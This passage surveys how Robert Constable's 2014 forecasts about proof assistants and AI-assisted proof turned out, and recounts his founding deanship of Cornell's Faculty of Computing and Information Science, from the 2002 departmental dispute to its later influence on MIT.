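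Amazon now sells a tool that takes this approach. It translates a chatbot's answer into logic and checks it against rules the customer has supplied, such as a refund policy. The weak point is the translation, which a language model performs and can get wrong. Researchers have also proved some facts about neural networks directly. In 2017 a group at Stanford proved that small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions would never give certain kinds of bad advice in particular situations. Such results are useful, but they fall far short of a complete specification of what a network should do, and nobody knows how to write one for most learned systems.

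Constable expected machine learning to help proof assistants eventually. Programs would learn from experts how to handle parts of a proof, and the proof assistant would check the result. A mistake by one of these programs could then waste time but could not get a false theorem accepted, much as with Nuprl's tactics.

His other remarks on AI are brief. Near the end of the interview, he speculated that humans may be a species whose role is to preserve and spread information, and that nature might one day treat evolved proof assistants "as part of us". In the 2015 lecture notes, Constable included "the limits and hazards of deep learning" among the subjects that type theory could help people understand, but he did not specify the hazards. He does not appear to have made any later public statement on AI risk or policy.

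### How the 2014 forecasts turned out

Constable told Muehlhauser that he was confident about predictions five to seven years ahead, had "ideas and hopes" about ten years and held "beliefs" about the long term. His forecast about machine learning, which had no date, has come true more completely than his others. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean. It learned from human proofs, as Constable had described, but it also attempted millions of problems and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

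By 2026 AI systems were producing proofs of major open problems for Lean to check. One was OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematician John D. Cook estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that putting it into Lean by hand would have taken 132,800 hours of work, or 800 hours a page. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate is rough, because Cook assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and the 17 hours do not measure how much computing OpenAI used. Even so, the saving is very large, and if it carries over to software, it could help with the problem Constable described in 2015, because an AI system could redo a proof whenever the program changed.

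Constable was too cautious about industry. He expected no major industrial effort for at least ten years, and thought the methods would remain too expensive for widespread use. But Amazon built a large automated reasoning group within a few years, and uses its tools to tell customers whether their settings expose stored data to the public. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began using cryptographic code that Adam Chlipala's group at MIT had generated with Coq. This code is correct by construction in Constable's sense. Companies remain interested. *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI* (Young, 2026) reports on a talk at Columbia University by Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president, about neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned models with logical reasoning. However, Constable was right about cost for most of the period, and most software still has no proof of correctness.

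He also predicted that formal methods would be used in cyber warfare, for both attack and defence. The defensive use is easier to confirm. A programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, put seL4 and other verified software on an unmanned helicopter. The programme gave professional hackers access to part of the onboard computer, but they could not break into the rest.

His hope for research teams working together online through a shared proof assistant has also come true. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started a project to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million questions in all. Volunteers wrote proofs in Lean or generated them with programs. Tao did not have to know or trust the contributors, because Lean checked their work.

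In 2014, Constable thought Coq and OCaml, the language Coq is written in, had a chance of being widely adopted in universities. He expected such teaching to reach open online courses within five years, and then select colleges and top high schools. His prediction about universities has partly come true. Students in a logic course at Saarland Informatics Campus, for example, are told to have Coq working in the first week, and the course lists Constable's survey of computational type theory as a resource. But Lean, which he did not mention, has become more popular than Coq among mathematicians.

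Schools have been much slower to adopt proof assistants. In the Herbrand lecture, Constable predicted that "something revolutionary" would happen when they reached schools, but there is little sign that they have become a regular part of lessons anywhere. Curious pupils can play the Natural Number Game, a free website that Kevin Buzzard and Mohammad Pedramfar of Imperial College London released in 2019. In one of the early levels, players prove in Lean that 0 + n = n.

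## Founding dean of computing at Cornell

In July 1999 Cornell made Constable the first dean of its new Faculty of Computing and Information Science (FCIS). Like the deans of Cornell's colleges, he reported to the provost, the university's chief academic officer. FCIS could appoint professors, but it admitted no students, and its professors also belonged to other colleges. The mathematician William Thurston, for example, held a joint appointment in FCIS and the mathematics department.

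Students belonged to the older colleges as well. A computer science student could enrol in either the College of Engineering or the College of Arts and Sciences. Students from both could sit in the same lectures, but each met the general requirements of their own college and received its degree.

### Why Constable wanted a separate faculty

FCIS's founding statement, reprinted in the University at Albany's *Academic Advisory Committee Agenda* (2007), described computing and information science as "relevant to every academic discipline". Constable expanded on this argument in a talk in Zurich, *What Deans of Informatics Should Tell Their University Presidents* (2006). He argued that the Industrial Revolution had extended muscle power, and universities had responded by creating colleges of engineering. Computers were now extending brain power, so he expected universities to create colleges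 of computing.

One of his examples came from plant breeding. Steven Tanksley, a Cornell plant geneticist, had found a gene that affects tomato size. Ron Elber, a computer scientist, used a computer to compare the gene's protein with proteins of known shape, and found a likely resemblance to human Ras, which helps control cell growth and can cause cancer when it mutates. Elber could easily have missed this if he had only compared the two proteins' chemical sequences letter by letter. The proteins that carry oxygen in mammals and in some plants, for instance, have much the same shape although only about 15 percent of their sequences match.

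Constable wanted computer scientists to take part in such discoveries as partners, not just to supply other researchers with software. He estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the professors in most fields would want a link to a centre of computing research. At Cornell that meant 80 to 110 people, far more than a typical department has.

The tomato example shows that a biologist can need a computer scientist, but it doesn't show that they need a new faculty to work together. Tanksley and Elber published their result in 2000, when FCIS was a year old, so their work probably did not depend on it. Hiring and degrees provide a better argument for the faculty. Constable and Richardson (2009) wrote in *CRA-Deans Committee Formed* that all of Cornell's other colleges needed access to computing programmes. If no single unit was strong enough to provide them, each college would spend money separately.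 A college-level unit could also create departments and define new degrees for the whole university, which a department inside engineering could not easily do.

### The dispute over computer science

Creating FCIS also moved the administration of the computer science department out of the College of Engineering. Provost Biddy Martin handled the department's budget, while Constable implemented it and directed appointments and promotions. Some professors in both Engineering and Arts and Sciences opposed the change.

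By June 2001 the disagreement had reached the university's president, Hunter Rawlings. Philip Lewis, the dean of Arts and Sciences, had sent Constable an e-mail urging him to work towards a compromise with Engineering. According to a letter by Lewis quoted in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Lewis*, Rawlings summoned Lewis on 27 June and objected forcefully to the e-mail's rhetoric. This suggests that Constable had some support from the president, although Rawlings may have disliked only the tone.

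The next year, the argument centred on a document known unofficially as the "Garza Agreement". Cutberto Garza, a former vice provost, and other professors had drawn it up several years earlier to settle the future of computing at Cornell. Martin had put it aside until the College of Engineering had a permanent dean. According to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Computer Science Dept. Controversy Forces Change*, many professors thought the agreement required the department to return to Engineering's administration. Constable and Charles Van Loan, the department's director of undergraduate studies, thought it was more flexible. Van Loan insisted "It's not a divorce" and called their opponents "strict constructionists" who believed that computer science was leaving Engineering.

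J. Robert Cooke, whom Cornell's professors had elected dean of the university faculty, doubted the department's motives. He said the dispute was "a struggle for control of financial resources" and political power, however people presented it. Van Loan found this somewhat cynical. Constable replied that money mattered to him only as it affected the quality of education.

Cooke was right that money and control were at stake, since the department's budget and promotions no longer went through Engineering, but the academic argument could still be true. Van Loan said a department inside a traditional college would find it very hard to keep up with new developments in computing. His colleague Fred Schneider valued the freedom to grow in directions the department chose, and expected students in other subjects to take its ideas back to their own fields. Martin declined to take a side, but said it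 was a mistake to reduce anyone's arguments to political motives.

Lewis thought that running a single department by itself would cause trouble in the long run, particularly over appointments and promotions. FCIS also included a programme in computer graphics, but computer science was its only full department at first. In a larger college, a dean can compare candidates for promotion across many departments.

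Rawlings and Martin, who had the final decision, decided in 2002 that computer science professors would belong to both the College of Engineering and FCIS. The arrangement was in place by September. It let Engineering keep the department and Constable keep a faculty at the level of a college. It is less clear how the two deans divided control of budgets and promotions, which had worried Cooke and Lewis most.

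Rawlings and Martin also forced Lewis to resign that summer. They complained that he had a "corrosive style", which Lewis considered too vague to be an explanation. The e-mail to Constable was probably at most a small part of the reason, because Lewis had also clashed with them over admissions, the life sciences and the university's logo.

The joint arrangement has lasted. Cornell University's *Academic Departments*, from December 2008, lists computer science under Engineering, Arts and Sciences, and FCIS. The university's *Courses of Study 2024-2025* (2024) still lists the department as affiliated with both Engineering and Arts and Sciences.

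### Information science, statistics and a building

Information science was the main new subject that FCIS developed under Constable. It covers how people use computers, how to design information systems, and how those systems affect law, the economy and culture. For example, a computer scientist might look for a faster way to search a library of research papers, while an information scientist might watch readers use the library to find out why they miss the papers they need.

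Cornell first offered information science as a minor in 2002, but had no space for the researchers. Constable had hoped to house them in Rhodes Hall, which he thought was probably the most crowded building on campus. He told The Cornell Daily Sun that the university had to choose between an office off campus and turning down generous grants (*Information Science Moves to College Ave*, 2002). It leased 10,000 square feet of a former bookshop for ten years. The researchers planned to work there on a national digital library for science and on arXiv, the online archive of research papers created by the physicist Paul Ginsparg. The space would also include a laboratory for testing how people used such services.

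The first five students to major in information science graduated in 2005. By that October, the major and a doctoral programme were open to students in three colleges: Engineering, Arts and Sciences, and Agriculture and Life Sciences. Constable started the subject at Cornell, but it was still a programme in the 2008 list and had become a department by 2013. Others therefore finished turning it into a department, although some accounts credit Constable with creating it.

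The Department of Statistical Science joined FCIS in 2005 while remaining in the College of Agriculture and Life Sciences, much as computer science had remained in Engineering. This partly answered Lewis's objection, since FCIS now had a second full department. Cornell's statisticians were still divided among several departments, however. In 2008 the school of industrial and labor relations still had a separate department of social statistics, and Agriculture had one for biological statistics and computational biology.

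FCIS also supported double majors that combined computer science with other subjects, which helped to attract more women to computer science.

In January 2006 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave Cornell $25 million towards a building for FCIS, whose professors were scattered across the campus. Bill Gates had visited in 2004 and met faculty members. Sylvia Mathews, the foundation's chief operating officer, told The Cornell Daily Sun that Cornell could be a model for bringing computer science into many other subjects (*Gates Foundation Gives $25 Million for Building*, 2006). Constable's own case for FCIS was similar, which suggests that the new structure helped attract the money.

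The gift covered half the expected $50 million cost. Cornell had not yet chosen a site, and the computer scientist Kenneth Birman, who chaired the building committee, said there were more than a dozen possibilities. The cost later rose to $60 million, so Cornell had to find another $35 million. Constable's successor, Daniel Huttenlocher, took on much of the remaining work and announced in 2010 that Cornell would finance the building without new debt. Gates opened the building on 1 October 2014, five years after Constable had left the deanship.

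### From FCIS to the Bowers College

Constable announced in June 2008 that he would step down the following year. Martin, who had stayed neutral in the 2002 dispute, credited him with the idea of FCIS and its execution. Constable was still dean in May 2009, when his article with Richardson appeared, and Huttenlocher took over later that year.

Cutler reported in *Cornell Taps New Computing and Information Science Dean* that FCIS had more than 80 affiliated professors in 2013, when Haym Hirsh was about to succeed Huttenlocher. By 2022 there were 62 full-time professors in computer science, 42 in information science and about 18 in statistics, or about 122 in all. Constable had forecast that 80 to 110 professors in other fields would want a link to computing. The 2022 total is slightly higher, but it isn't a direct comparison because most of those professors were specialists in FCIS's own subjects.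 The figures don't show how many historians or biologists took up the offer.

In December 2020 FCIS became the Ann S. Bowers College of Computing and Information Science. Bowers, a Cornell graduate and former Intel and Apple executive, gave more than $100 million to create it. Kavita Bala, dean of FCIS since that August, was the new college's first dean. She became Cornell's provost in January 2025. That November, Sorin Lerner, who had chaired computer science and engineering at the University of California, San Diego, began a five-year term as dean.

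The college still relies on Cornell's other colleges to admit its undergraduates. In 2022, about 2,000 undergraduates were majoring in its subjects, and 76 percent of all Cornell undergraduates were taking at least one of its courses. Information science now has nearly 500 majors, more than 200 master's students and 89 doctoral students, according to Cornell's description of the department.

Constable had predicted that students in every field would want to learn about computing, and the 76 percent figure supports that prediction. But FCIS probably caused little of the growth in majors. Cornell's enrolments in the college's subjects rose about sixfold in the decade before 2022, after Constable had left the deanship, and computing enrolments were surging at American universities however they organised the subject. Because of FCIS, Cornell already had majors in three colleges when the students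 came, but the university still ran short of space and teachers. In 2022, students from other subjects could not take advanced computer science courses, and the college was planning another building beside Gates Hall.

### Did other universities copy it?

The directory entry *Cornell University*, published by iSchools, an international association of information schools, describes FCIS as a "blueprint" that others still emulate. Other universities had already raised computing to the level of a college. Carnegie Mellon had a School of Computer Science by the end of the 1980s, and Georgia Tech had a founding dean for its College of Computing from 1990, nine years before FCIS. In his 2006 talk, Constable counted over a dozen colleges of computing in North America, along with more than 20 information schools, some of which had started as schools for librarians.

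The deans of such colleges began meeting in July 2000, a year after FCIS opened. By 2009 their group represented nearly forty colleges and schools. Constable and Richardson wrote that many computing colleges were adding information science and many information schools were adding computer science. Cornell was part of this movement, but it had started only a few years before the others, so it is very unlikely that they were all following its example.

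There is better evidence that its information science major was influential. The *Report of the Academic Advisory Committee* (2007), which advised the University at Albany, in New York State, on its own college of computing, recommended a new major in information. It named the majors at Cornell and the University of California, Irvine, as examples that other universities were considering and adopting. But two of the committee's four members were Constable and Richardson, the deans responsible for those majors, so this was not an independent judgment. By 2015 Albany's leaders had decided to turn its computing college into a college of engineering and applied science, after taking advice from experts, including some from Cornell.

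The strongest evidence of FCIS's influence elsewhere comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In February 2019 MIT chose Huttenlocher as the first dean of its College of Computing. He had helped found FCIS and had led Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York City. In *Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean* (2019), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he said he wanted to build computing into other subjects without letting it absorb them, as mathematics had become part of many fields in different ways. He had also learned at Cornell to be explicit about goals that might conflict, and at MIT he already saw a conflict between deep research in computer science and its wide use in other fields.

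MIT later placed its department of electrical engineering and computer science in both the School of Engineering and the new college, an arrangement that closely resembles Cornell's 2002 settlement. Huttenlocher knew Cornell's arrangement first-hand because he had been a computer science professor there during the dispute. But MIT had announced its college in October 2018, with a $350 million gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, before choosing Huttenlocher to lead it. Working groups of professors, staff and students were also due to report on the college's structure before he took office. Cornell's example may well have shaped how MIT organised its college, but it was probably not why MIT created one.
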